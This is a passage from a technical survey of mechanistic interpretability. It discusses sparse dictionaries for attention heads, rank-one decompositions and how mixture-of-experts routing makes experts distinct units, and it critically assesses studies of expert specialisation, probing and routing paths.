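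Each dictionary direction consists of one slice per head, and Kissane and colleagues used the length of a slice to measure how much its head contributes to the feature. For each of the 144 heads, they inspected the ten features to which it contributes the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimate that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. They also confirmed, without the autoencoder, that one head is polysemantic. It mattered more than any other head in its layer for both copying digits and completing web addresses.

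The estimate depends on what counts as one behaviour. The answer-selection head copies many unrelated kinds of content, so this method would probably classify it as polysemantic, although Luger and colleagues suspect that it does one thing. The slice lengths also depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside a head. Doubling V and halving O leaves the head's output unchanged, but it doubles that head's part of the stacked vector and would tend to lengthen its slices. Multiplying each slice by the head's own O before measuring it would remove this dependence.

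The features helped Kissane and colleagues form hypotheses that they could then test by other means. GPT-2 small has two seemingly redundant induction heads in layer 5. The features suggested that head 5.1 needs at least two matching tokens before it acts, while head 5.5 needs only one. To test this, the researchers took real examples with a longer match and replaced all but the last matching token. Head 5.1's average attention to the predicted token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

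Kissane and colleagues also clarified the position signal in the indirect-object circuit. Three features suggested that the induction heads encode whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the induction layers' outputs at the repeated name with outputs from altered sentences. When the altered sentences had different names and extra text in two places, 93% of the gap between the two names' scores remained, compared with 43% when the only change was from "and" to "alongside".

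These autoencoders take the results of attention as given. Together with the original attention patterns, they can show which earlier tokens contributed to a feature, but not why the heads attended to those tokens.

### Many small heads in place of a few large ones

Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the method in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, learns where to attend as well as what to write. It replaces a sublayer with thousands of small heads and trains them to reproduce the sublayer's output:

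1. Each small head has an OV circuit of rank one, so it reads one direction, writes one direction, and carries a single number.
2. Its queries and keys are as large as those of an original head, and a group of 64 or 128 small heads shares them.
3. At each position, only the small heads with the largest values contribute to the output.

In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 small heads replace the 12 original ones. They have 96 separate QK circuits, and 64 of them are active at each token. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 32,000 replace the original 32.

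One small head in Pythia performs induction only for "you", and draws almost equally on two original induction heads. Other small heads perform induction for last names or for abbreviations. In Llama, six heads read the two numbers in "36+62=". For the first number, one head responds to values from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that meets all three conditions. When GPT-4o explained the units and predicted their behaviour from the explanations, the small heads scored higher than attention autoencoders in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the rest.

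The paper estimates that about 25% of its units span several original heads. This conflicts with one of its appendices, which reports that about half of the units need more than one head to cover 90% of their output.

The small heads learn their own QK circuits, but the reconstruction became much worse when their queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of an original head, or when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads. The researchers concede that a group of small heads with one QK circuit is almost the same as an ordinary head with sparsity imposed on each value coordinate. Like ReLU on neurons, this sparsity acts on each coordinate separately, so the replacement has a privileged basis inside each group, which the original head lacks. The small heads don't simply copy the original QK circuits, since fixing their QK weights to the original ones left 12.4% of the variance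 unexplained, compared with 11.3% when they learned from a random start.

Both kinds of dictionary can contain many dead units, which never activate. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) traces this to attention outputs, which effectively fill only about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for feed-forward outputs. Many units initialised in random directions therefore point largely away from the data. In an autoencoder with a million features, initialising the features within the space that the outputs occupy and using an optimiser suited to sparse updates cut the share of dead features from 87% to under 1%. For Low-Rank Sparse Attention, the fix is to initialise the new units from the original heads' subspaces and QK weights, which makes them depend even more on those heads.

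### The cost of rank-one pieces

All these methods, including multi-token transcoders and VPD, use units that each write a single direction. They all face the same objection, which is that they turn a behaviour such as copying into a long list. One sentence can say that an induction head can copy whatever token it finds, including random ones, but the dictionaries return a unit for "board", another for "you", and hundreds more. A unit for "board" gives no reason to expect the head to copy an unfamiliar name.

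Singular vectors don't always give a unique way to divide a head into directions. Suppose an OV circuit doubles every vector in a plane. Its two singular values are equal, so any perpendicular pair of unit vectors in the plane can serve as its singular vectors, including (1, 0) and (0, 1) or, approximately, (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). The more uniformly a head copies, the less reason there is to prefer one set of directions over another. In this example, the plane is a better unit than any single direction in it.

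An analyst can always split a head's output exactly into rank-one units. Because the output is linear in the OV circuit, a head with 64 value coordinates is equivalent to 64 heads that share its attention pattern and write one direction each. The split makes the explanation longer, however, and an analyst who then groups the 64 pieces under the label "copying" is using the larger unit again.

The QK circuit can't be split into separate heads in this way, because of the softmax. A head whose QK circuit has rank one computes each score by multiplying one number from the query by one number from the key. The keys' scores therefore fall in the same order for every query with a positive number, and in the reverse order for every query with a negative number. If the keys for A, B and C have the numbers 1, 2 and 3, no query gives B the highest score, so the head can't match each token with its own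 earlier copy. Two dimensions are enough in principle, because the keys can lie around a circle, but neighbouring scores get closer as the number of tokens grows. This fits the poor results of Low-Rank Sparse Attention with small queries and keys, and the paper on that method suggests that induction may need many dimensions for the same reason.

One compromise is to split the output into rank-one pieces and group those that share a QK circuit. In Low-Rank Sparse Attention, pieces in the same group often have related functions, but the researchers found no clear connection in meaning within some groups.

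## How routing separates one expert from another

Every attention head runs on every token, and each head has its own softmax, which separates it from the others. In a mixture-of-experts sublayer, each expert gets its own score for each token, and only the few experts with the highest scores run. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large recent model of this kind, the router chooses 6 of 384 experts per token in most sublayers (DeepSeek, 2026). The model uses only 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters on any one token. Designers use this arrangement to save computation, but it also makes each expert a distinct unit.

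### From scores to output

A mixture-of-experts sublayer takes the place of an ordinary feed-forward sublayer. Its router is a matrix with one row rᵢ for each expert. For a stream vector x, the sublayer computes its output in five steps:

1. The router gives each expert a score, zᵢ = rᵢ·x.
2. It selects the K experts with the highest scores.
3. A softmax over the selected scores gives the routing weights: gᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), where j runs over the selected experts. All other experts have weight 0.
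4. Each selected expert, which is a small feed-forward network, computes its own output Eᵢ(x).
5. The sublayer adds the weighted sum Σᵢ gᵢEᵢ(x) to the stream.

Suppose a router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the two with the highest scores run. Experts 1 and 2 then run with weights of 0.73 and 0.27. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) call the ratio of active to total experts "routing sparsity". A smaller ratio means sparser routing. The ratio is 0.5 in this example and about 0.016 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

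If the second score falls gradually while the others stay fixed, the weight of expert 2 shrinks smoothly, reaching 0.12 when the score reaches 0. Just below 0, expert 3 has the higher score, so the router selects it instead of expert 2, also with a weight of 0.12. If the three experts output (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) for this token, the weighted sum jumps from (0.88, 0.12) to (0.88, −0.12), although x has barely changed. The size of the jump is the routing weight times the difference between the two experts' outputs.

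Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, study where the model's output jumps. The router divides the input space into regions, each with a fixed set of active experts, and the output changes smoothly within a region. At a typical boundary, one active expert ties with one inactive expert. More experts can tie, but inputs near those ties fill a vanishingly small share of the space. Tran Huu and colleagues also prove that an input drifting at random will eventually cross a boundary, and that the first crossing almost surely swaps just one expert for another.

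Experts can be separate without jumps in the output. *ReMoE* (2024) replaces the selection step with a ReLU, so an expert's weight has already fallen to 0 when the expert drops out. This removes the jumps, but each expert still has its own weight, and an inactive expert still contributes nothing.

Models also differ in how they compute the weights. According to *MaskCoFT* (2026), Mixtral-8×7B divides by the sum over the selected experts, as in step 3, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite takes the softmax over all experts and keeps the selected values unchanged. In the example, the kept values would be 0.64 and 0.24. DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5 use a sigmoid instead of a softmax, according to *CIPHER-MoE* (2026). DeepSeek-V4 uses the square root of a smoothed ReLU. The choice affects which changes to the router leave the function the same.

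### Changes that leave the function the same

Reordering the experts doesn't change the layer's output if the router's rows are reordered the same way, because each expert keeps its score and the order of a sum doesn't matter.

With softmax weights, adding the same vector c to every router row also leaves the output unchanged. Each score zᵢ becomes zᵢ + c·x, so the scores stay in the same order and the same experts run. Their weights stay the same too, because every term in the softmax gains the factor exp(c·x), which cancels. A key bias is redundant in attention for the same reason.

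Only the differences between router rows affect what the model computes. The rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but adding (5, 5) to both gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which are nearly parallel, with a cosine of 0.98. Cosines between router rows, like angles between queries, are therefore not properties of the function the model computes.

A sigmoid doesn't have this symmetry. If we apply it to the scores 2 and 1 and divide by the sum, the weights are 0.55 and 0.45. If we first subtract 2 from every score, the same two experts run, but their weights are 0.65 and 0.35.

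Tran, Bui and colleagues (2025) prove in *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* that reordering and shifting are the only symmetries of softmax routing with at least two active experts. Among other conditions, the proof requires that the differences between successive router rows are linearly independent and that no two experts agree throughout any region of inputs. Experts built with ReLU can violate the second condition. With one active expert, step 3 always gives a weight of 1, so multiplying every router row by the same positive number also changes nothing.

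The theorem determines each expert only on the inputs that reach it. On other inputs, an expert can compute anything without affecting the model's output. So an analyst who feeds an expert tokens that the router would send to other experts learns about that expert's weights but not about the model's function.

Tran and colleagues treat experts as black boxes, so their theorem doesn't cover changes inside one. Many recent experts have the form

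E(x) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The neurons are the coordinates of this product. One can reorder them, or multiply a row of W_up by any nonzero number and divide the matching column of W_down by it. Neither change mixes two neurons, so the neurons inside an expert keep the special status they have in any feed-forward sublayer.

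Exchanging neurons between two experts generally changes the layer's output. If neuron 5 moves from expert 1 to expert 2 in the example, its contribution has a weight of 0.27 instead of 0.73, and it disappears on tokens where only expert 1 runs. The architecture therefore defines both the experts and the neurons within them as distinct units.

### How experts differ from heads

An expert is made of neurons, which the architecture defines as separate units, whereas the coordinates within a head are arbitrary. An analyst who finds a whole expert too coarse can therefore examine its individual neurons.

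An expert that isn't selected for a token contributes exactly zero, unlike an attention head, which always has to attend somewhere. In a DeepSeek-V4-Pro sublayer, an analyst can therefore rule out direct contributions from 378 of the 384 experts for any token without measuring anything.

Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert may output a vector close to zero, so selection shows only that the expert could have contributed.

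Routing also makes ablation ambiguous. In the example, setting the output of expert 2 to zero leaves 0.73E₁(x). Setting its score to minus infinity instead brings in expert 3, and the sublayer outputs 0.88E₁(x) + 0.12E₃(x). The first intervention shows what expert 2 contributes to the sum, and the second shows how well the model performs without it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) uses both kinds of intervention.

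### Keeping the experts busy

Without intervention, training tends to concentrate tokens on a few experts and leave the others undertrained. One common remedy adds an auxiliary loss, N Σᵢ fᵢPᵢ, where N is the number of experts, fᵢ is the share of assignments that expert i receives, and Pᵢ is its average probability in a softmax over all experts. With four experts used equally, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If two of the four receive all the tokens and all the probability, split equally, the loss is 4 × 2 × (½ × ½) = 2.

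Another method adds a bias to each expert's score when selecting experts, but not when computing the weights. After each training step, the bias goes up a little for experts that received too few tokens and down for those that received too many. If expert 3 in the example has a bias of 1.5, it ranks above expert 2 and runs, but its weight still comes from its original score of 0. DeepSeek-V4 uses this method and a small auxiliary loss that prevents extreme imbalance within a single sequence.

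With either method, the router may send a token to an expert partly because that expert had received too few tokens before. An analyst therefore can't assume that each token went to the expert best suited to it.

Balancing also affects which properties of a token the router responds to. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) treat each stream vector as a component shared by all tokens plus one that varies. They prove, for small scores and a simplified balancing loss, that training pushes the router towards a state where the shared component adds almost the same amount to every expert's score, and so has little effect on which experts are chosen. They saw signs of this in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with an auxiliary loss, but not in Trinity-Mini-Base, which was trained without one. The two models also used different optimisers, so the comparison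 doesn't isolate the cause.

### Small experts and shared experts

*DeepSeekMoE* (2024) introduced two changes that many later models adopted in some form. The first splits each expert into several smaller ones and activates proportionally more of them, so computation stays the same. With 16 experts and 2 active, there are 120 possible combinations. Splitting each expert into four gives 64 experts with 8 active, and about 4.4 billion combinations.

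The second change reserves some experts to run on every token. These shared experts are meant to hold knowledge that all tokens need, so the routed experts don't each have to store a copy. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), each shared expert takes the place of one routed expert, which keeps the computation constant. In the example with 64 small experts, one shared expert leaves 63 routed ones, 7 of which are active.

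Both changes improved performance in DeepSeekMoE's ablations, but they don't depend on each other. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen3-235B-A22B uses 128 small experts with 8 active and no shared expert.

Shared experts are units in a weaker sense than routed ones. If a sublayer has two shared experts that always run with a weight of 1, their summed output is the same as that of a single feed-forward network with twice as many neurons. Swapping neurons between the two experts doesn't change that output, so the boundary between them is arbitrary by the test of symmetries. The architecture only separates the shared experts as a group from the routed experts.

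Experts can also be split until each is the size of a single neuron. Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small models, with 76 to 84 million parameters, that have 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert is a neuron with its own routing weight. It reads one direction of the stream, applies SiLU, and writes one direction. An "expert" can therefore be anything from a single neuron to a large network.

### Router rows and experts learn from the same tokens

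*Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026) shows why training links each router row to what its expert computes, even though the router and the experts have separate weights.

When the router sends a token vector x to expert i, the router row rᵢ enters the calculation only through rᵢ·x, so the gradient of the loss with respect to rᵢ is a multiple of x. Each row w of the expert's W_gate and W_up enters only through w·x, so its gradient is also a multiple of x. Under ordinary gradient descent, the router row and the rows of its expert therefore accumulate the same token vectors with different coefficients. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

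An expert that doesn't run on a token receives no gradient from the prediction loss on that token. If the weights come from a softmax over only the selected experts, its router row receives none either. With a softmax over all experts, the unselected expert's score still appears in the denominator, so the loss also moves its router row along the token's input vector x.

If coupling occurs, tokens with high router scores should also produce large values inside the selected expert. Ahrac and colleagues tested this on the final tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia titles in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Among selected experts, the lengths of W_gate x and W_up x tended to increase with the score in all three models. Comparing selected with unselected experts on the same tokens gave less consistent results. Selected experts had larger values for both matrices in OLMoE, but only for W_gate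 in Qwen and mainly for W_up in DeepSeek.

They also removed the component along the router row from the selected experts' inputs, one OLMoE layer at a time, without changing which experts ran or their weights. In 15 of 16 layers, this raised the loss 1.6 to 54 times as much as the median increase from removing each of 32 perpendicular directions taken from the same experts' weights. So the direction that draws a token to an expert usually also matters for what the expert does with that token. But it was the most harmful direction to remove in only one layer. In most of the others, one to four of the perpendicular directions were more harmful to remove.

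Under AdamW, the updates no longer point exactly along x, and Ahrac and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are therefore not guaranteed to align. In OLMoE, the correlation between scores and expert activity declined after about 20,000 training steps but stayed positive.

### Whether load balancing breaks the coupling

Ahrac and colleagues argue that the auxiliary loss breaks the coupling because it sends a gradient along x to every router row, whichever experts run. They trained two models with one billion parameters from the same starting weights. With the auxiliary loss, the average cosine between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 in an early, a middle and a late layer. With biases instead, it was 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13. (The first model also had a second penalty on its router scores.)

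The cosines are weaker evidence than they seem, because adding the same vector to every row can raise them without changing a softmax router's output. The softmax uses only the differences between rows, so a shared component does not leave it less information to distinguish experts, contrary to what Ahrac and colleagues suggest. Subtracting the average row first, as Tran and colleagues do when they match experts between models, would make the comparison more informative. Load balancing may weaken coupling, but "breaks" is too strong, because OLMoE also used an auxiliary loss and showed the most consistent coupling of the three public models.

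In a further experiment, Ahrac and colleagues tested how much of a router's behavior coupling can explain. They replaced the learned router rows with running averages of the tokens each expert had received. The new router compared each token with these averages by cosine similarity, and adjustable biases balanced the load across experts. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 15.40, up from 15.01 with a learned router and biases. The busiest expert received 3.7% more tokens than average, compared with 8.4% for the learned router.

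Simple averages over past tokens reproduce much of a learned router's effect, at least in the one small model tested. They did worst on rare tokens and on tokens whose scores were close to the selection cutoff, so a learned router does more than keep averages.

### What routing does not guarantee

A router can send two dissimilar tokens to the same expert. For example, a router row (1, 0) gives a score of 1 to both (1, 10) and (1, −10), although these vectors point in almost opposite directions. The router chooses experts using only its scores, so it can't distinguish tokens that differ only in directions that don't affect any score.

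Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that, in five trained models, tokens with similar residual stream vectors always had similar router scores, but tokens with very different vectors sometimes had similar scores too. Even tokens with similar vectors need not share a topic or function that a person would recognise.

In the first three mixture-of-experts sublayers of DeepSeek-V4, the router chooses experts by applying a fixed hash function to each token's number in the vocabulary, without comparing tokens. "Paris" and a semicolon could therefore share an expert only because of their numbers. These experts are as separate as any others, since each runs only on the tokens assigned to it.

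Training may even encourage each expert to process unrelated tokens. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) point out in *RouterInterp* that a small training batch contains only a few topics. If load balancing requires an even spread within each batch, the router has to divide the tokens of one topic among many experts, and each expert then receives tokens from many topics during training. Larger batches reduce this pressure because they contain more topics.

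The argument for superposition in neurons has also been applied to whole experts. By this argument, an expert should suffer less interference when the features it combines are unrelated than when they are related. Lasy and colleagues report evidence of experts that mix unrelated features in two open models.

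## Whether single experts have coherent functions

The developers of Mixtral, an early open mixture-of-experts model, looked for experts that specialise in a topic and were surprised to find no obvious pattern, as Lasy and colleagues recount. Other researchers have found experts that respond more to certain domains, such as code or biology, or mainly to particular tokens and points of syntax. In 2026, four research groups proposed different explanations for these mixed results. An expert might have a single function that is much narrower than a domain, or it might serve several unrelated features. Or the expert might be the wrong unit, and coherent functions might belong to the path that a token takes through experts in several layers, or to groups of neurons spread over many experts.

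### Superposition in a toy mixture of experts

Features that the router sends to different experts can't interfere with each other, so we might expect less superposition in experts than in an ordinary feed-forward sublayer. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested this by adding a router to the toy model of superposition. A dense model (one without experts) compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstructed them. Three other models divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. The dense model represented the most features per dimension, and the models with more experts represented fewer. The dense model also had the lowest reconstruction error, although the models with more experts came close.

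This comparison changes the number of experts but hardly changes the routing sparsity, since 20–25% of the experts ran on each input in all three models. In another experiment, only one expert ran at a time while the total grew from one to two or three, so routing became sparser. The experts again showed less superposition. But each expert kept its size, so adding experts also added dimensions. Two experts with one dimension each can store two features without overlap, which a single such expert can't do. So neither experiment shows that sparser routing itself reduces superposition.

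The toy model also gives some indication of how closely experts are tied to particular features. In 100 models with ten experts each and standard random starting weights, 461 of the 1,000 experts stored no feature cleanly, and 387 stored exactly one. On average, an expert with one clean feature handled about 10% of all inputs, 18% of inputs that contained its feature, and 67% of inputs that contained only that feature. Because the features in this artificial data are independent, the experiment can't show whether an expert would store related or unrelated ones.

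### Experts as specialists in narrow tasks

Herbst and colleagues argue that in real language models the whole expert is a good unit of analysis. Their case begins with neurons. They used sparse probing, which measures how well a few neurons can predict whether a token is an example of some concept. They tested 58 concepts from four categories (parts of speech, LaTeX, code and ordinary text) in 12 models:

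1. They collected up to 5,000 tokens per concept, half of them examples of it. For an expert, they kept only the tokens that the router sent there.
2. They picked the neurons whose average activation differed most between examples and other tokens, using between 1 and 64 neurons.
3. They trained a linear classifier on these neurons and computed its F1 score on held-out tokens. The F1 score combines the share of positive answers that are correct with the share of examples found, and 1 is perfect.
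4. For each concept, they reported the best layer of a dense model, or the best expert in any layer of a mixture-of-experts model.

A single neuron in the best expert often did almost as well as 64 neurons, while single neurons in dense models did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat the dense OLMo-7B, which uses seven times as many. Sparser models also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which activates about 6% of its experts, did better than Mixtral, which activates a quarter.

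The last step favours models with many experts. OLMoE has 16 layers of 64 experts, so its best expert is chosen from 1,024 candidates, compared with 16 in a dense model with as many layers. Suppose candidates in both models have independent scores from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The best of 16 would then average 0.79, and the best of 1,024 would average 0.86. The real advantage is probably smaller, because the best neuron in a dense layer comes from a larger pool. The trend with sparsity has the same problem, since Qwen3 has 128 experts per layer and Mixtral has 8.

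Filtering the tokens may also raise the experts' scores. If 90% of the tokens that reach an expert are examples of the concept, a classifier that always predicts the concept gets an F1 score of 0.95. Rebalancing the two classes after filtering would prevent this. To give both architectures the same number of candidates, one could also divide each dense sublayer into random groups of neurons and report the best group.

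Even a perfect probing result would only show that, for each concept, some expert has a clean neuron. That expert might have equally clean neurons for many unrelated concepts. Herbst and colleagues therefore need a second premise, that the router sends each expert a coherent family of tokens. They tested the two premises together by trying to describe whole experts.

For each expert, researchers searched a large text collection for the 20 passages where the length of the expert's output vector, multiplied by its routing weight, peaked highest. A language model read these passages, along with the tokens whose scores the expert raised most at the peaks, and wrote a one-sentence label. In a separate call, the same model judged which of 20 new passages fitted the label. The expert was active in ten of these, and other experts from the same layer were active in the other ten. Across 14 layers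 of three models, most labels had F1 scores above 0.8, and scores in Qwen3 were often above 0.9.

The labels usually describe an operation in a narrow context. One OLMoE expert closes brackets in LaTeX, another continues chemical and biological words after endings such as "-amine", and an expert in Qwen3 responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialize in fine-grained tasks, rather than being domain specialists or token processors.

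They supported this with a measurement that needs no labels. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and compared the clusters that each expert promotes with the average for its layer. In late layers of OLMoE, experts differed far more from the average when the clusters were small. This is evidence against experts specializing in broad domains, but it doesn't distinguish one narrow task from several unrelated ones. An expert that promotes closing brackets, Iranian place names and chemical endings would also differ strongly from the average on small clusters.

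### What attribution shows about an expert's effect

A label can describe the text around an expert's activity without describing what the expert contributes. Herbst and colleagues tested labels for this problem using sentences written to fit them. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should run at the last "the" and raise the score of the target word, "room". They chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers, had a language model write 20 such sentences per expert, and checked the sentences by hand. They then ranked all experts in the layer by how much each one's output directly raised the target word's score.

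In most cases, the expert ranked first or among the top eight. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, and an expert that doesn't run contributes zero, so any expert that runs and raises the target's score at all is in the top eight. Ranking first is therefore much stronger evidence than ranking elsewhere in the top eight.

The researchers also used sentences written for other experts as a control, and in 80% of these cases the expert didn't run. This is weak evidence of specialization, because only 8 of the 64 experts run on any given token, so an average expert is inactive on 87.5% of tokens anyway. The finding that experts ran consistently on the sentences written for them is more informative.

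This evidence, which Herbst and colleagues call causal, comes from direct logit attribution. The method multiplies an expert's output by the matrix that produces the final scores, after approximating the last normalisation step as linear. It measures one route by which the expert affects the prediction, but leaves out everything that later layers do with the expert's output. It also doesn't show what the model would predict without the expert. Other experts could compensate, as the backup name mover heads do in the indirect-object circuit.

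Ternovtsii and Bilak intervened on experts in their small models, where each expert is the size of one neuron. They labelled each expert by the words its output direction promotes. When they blocked an expert labelled as geographic, the probability of geographic words fell by 23%, while blocking a random expert had no effect. With the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%.

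Blocking an expert for numbers, or one for connectives such as "Moreover", had almost no effect because the router rarely chose these experts on the test prompts. Blocking an expert with a plausible label may therefore have no measurable effect, even on prompts chosen to suit that label.

### Experts that serve unrelated features

Text contains far more narrow topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so many topics and constructions must share an expert. Lasy and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. Under domain specialisation, an expert handles related topics, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures. Under superposed specialisation, it handles largely unrelated topics.

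To compare the two, they used features from sparse autoencoders in OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. For each expert, they estimated how much removing each feature would affect the router's selection of that expert, and kept the 20 features with the largest effects. A language model described each feature from the texts that activate it most. They sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning and counted how many clusters each expert's 20 features fell into.

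The count would be 1 if all the features belonged to one coherent domain, and would average 50 × (1 − 0.98²⁰), or about 16.6, if they fell at random into 50 equal clusters. The measured averages were 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. Lasy and colleagues take this as evidence for superposed specialisation, but note that experts keep some thematic coherence. The combinations they found included "C/C++ preprocessor directives" with "spices and herbs", and "medical conditions" with "electronic components".

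The averages lie about a third of the way from chance to a single cluster. Neither end of that scale is quite right, which makes it hard to judge how coherent the experts are. A medical expert could occupy several of the 50 clusters, so a single cluster is too strict a standard for a domain. If the clusters differ in size, random features would occupy fewer than 16.6 of them, and the experts would be closer to chance than they appear. Lasy and colleagues also assigned each feature to at most one expert. If two experts both respond to medical features, each loses some of them to the other, and less related features may take their place.

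A more basic difficulty is that the clusters group features by what the text is about. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, C code and academic citations might be spread across three clusters even though it does the same thing in each. Lasy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't determined whether experts group tokens that have similar content or tokens that need similar processing. However, it is hard to think of an operation that medical conditions and electronic components would both need but most other nouns would not.

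Their two theoretical reasons for expecting such mixtures are suggestive but not decisive. First, features that rarely occur together interfere little when they share an expert. Unrelated features often meet this condition, but so do closely related alternatives. For example, a token can't name both Monday and Tuesday, so an expert could store all the days of the week with little interference. Second, load balancing within small training batches forces the router to spread each topic over many experts. But OLMoE was trained on batches of about four million tokens, which should contain many topics, so this reason applies only weakly to OLMoE unless the balancing was done over much smaller parts of each batch.

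### Explaining when an expert runs

Lasy and colleagues turned their hypothesis into a method called RouterInterp. For each expert, it selects 45 features and collects passages in which a feature is active, some where the router chose the expert and some where it didn't. A language model compares the two sets and writes one description that covers all the features. Another model uses the description to judge which test passages contain tokens that the router sent to the expert. Only 15% of the test passages contain such tokens.

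They also ran this test on Herbst and colleagues' labelling method and on a simple list of the 100 tokens most often sent to each expert.

| Method | F1 score on gpt-oss-20b | F1 score on OLMoE |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Labels from the strongest outputs | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |

On OLMoE, labels from the strongest outputs did no better than the token list. For 19% of the experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones above 0.8, because marking every passage as positive scores 0.67 when half the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are. The new test also gave the scorer stricter instructions.

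RouterInterp's descriptions can list many separate conditions, which gives them an advantage over a single sentence. They predict routing better than one theme does, as superposed specialisation implies, but they leave much of it unexplained. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, fewer than half of the passages that matched a description had gone to the expert it described.

Even single-neuron experts usually have no single clear topic, at least by one measure, though more and smaller experts might each need to cover fewer features. In their models with single-neuron experts, Ternovtsii and Bilak inspected the ten words that each expert's output promotes most. In about 15% of experts, all ten clearly belonged to one category, such as European capitals or words for temporal order. They classified 65% as moderately polysemantic, and the rest mostly handled frequent tokens and fragments or turned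 one kind of word into another.

### Paths through several layers

Even if each expert is polysemantic, the sequence of experts that a token visits might have a clear meaning. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue for this view in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*. They begin by splitting the stream vector at each layer into a part that the router can read and a part that it can't.

The scores depend only on the component of the stream vector that lies in the space spanned by the router's rows. If a router has the rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the vector (3, 1, 5) has a visible part (3, 1, 0) and a blind part (0, 0, 5). In gpt-oss-20b, the stream has 2,880 dimensions, but the visible part lies in a space of at most 32, because the router has one row for each of the 32 experts.

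With softmax routing, the visible part may contain one direction that has no effect on routing, because adding the same vector to every router row can change the space the rows span without changing the routing. Using the differences between rows would remove this direction. The blind part doesn't have this problem, since it never affects the scores.

In six models, Ye and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the two parts to predict which expert would have the highest score. Classifiers trained on the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert about 99% of the time but the next layer's only about 35% of the time. Those trained on the blind part predicted the next layer's top expert 65–75% of the time and the current layer's about 67% of the time, although the blind part has no effect on the current layer's choice. A vector can therefore contain information about a routing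 choice without affecting that choice.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the directions that control routing change from layer to layer, and that experts process the blind part, which the current router doesn't read, to prepare the next routing decision. The numbers are consistent with the first conclusion but don't establish the second. In Qwen3, each router reads at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions. If the next router read an unrelated set of directions, about fifteen sixteenths of what it reads would lie in the current blind part on average. The blind part would then predict the next routing decision better than the part the current router reads, even if the experts in between did nothing to prepare it.

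The researchers then traced each token's path, meaning the sequence of top experts it was routed to across layers. They recorded paths through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b for about 10 million English, Chinese and Spanish tokens, and grouped tokens with identical paths. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained words such as "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat), and a third contained brand names. In Qwen3, 500 instances of the colon followed visibly different paths depending on whether they marked a type in Python code, introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes.

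With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are 32⁹, or about 35 trillion, possible paths. If every path were equally likely, we would expect only one or two pairs among 10 million tokens to share a path. Groups of tokens on the same path are therefore not due to chance, and their members must have similar stream vectors in all nine layers. But almost any rule that puts similar vectors together would produce narrow groups if it sorted tokens into 32 bins nine times, so we can learn little about routing from the narrowness alone.

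A comparison by Ye and colleagues supports this. In each layer, they sorted tokens into 32 clusters using only the visible part of the vector, only the blind part, or the whole vector. They then grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. In each of the three cases, at least 95% of the sampled groups passed an automatic check for interpretability.

Ten sampled members of a group included, on average, 4.3 distinct tokens for the visible part, 1.4 for the whole vector and 1.1 for the blind part. Most groups for the whole vector and the blind part were one word repeated. The visible part therefore seems to group different words by meaning or function. This may be partly because it has so few dimensions, since any small subspace loses some information about which word is present. Repeating the comparison with a random 32-dimensional subspace would show how much depends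 on the router.

Paths are also hard to use as units of explanation. The 10 million tokens can cover only a tiny fraction of the possible paths, so an analyst who labels the observed ones may keep finding new ones in new text. Each path records only the top expert in each layer, although gpt-oss-20b runs four, so two tokens on the same path can be processed by different experts. A path is more useful as a detailed description of the token than as a part of the network with a function.

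### Neurons that matter in one domain

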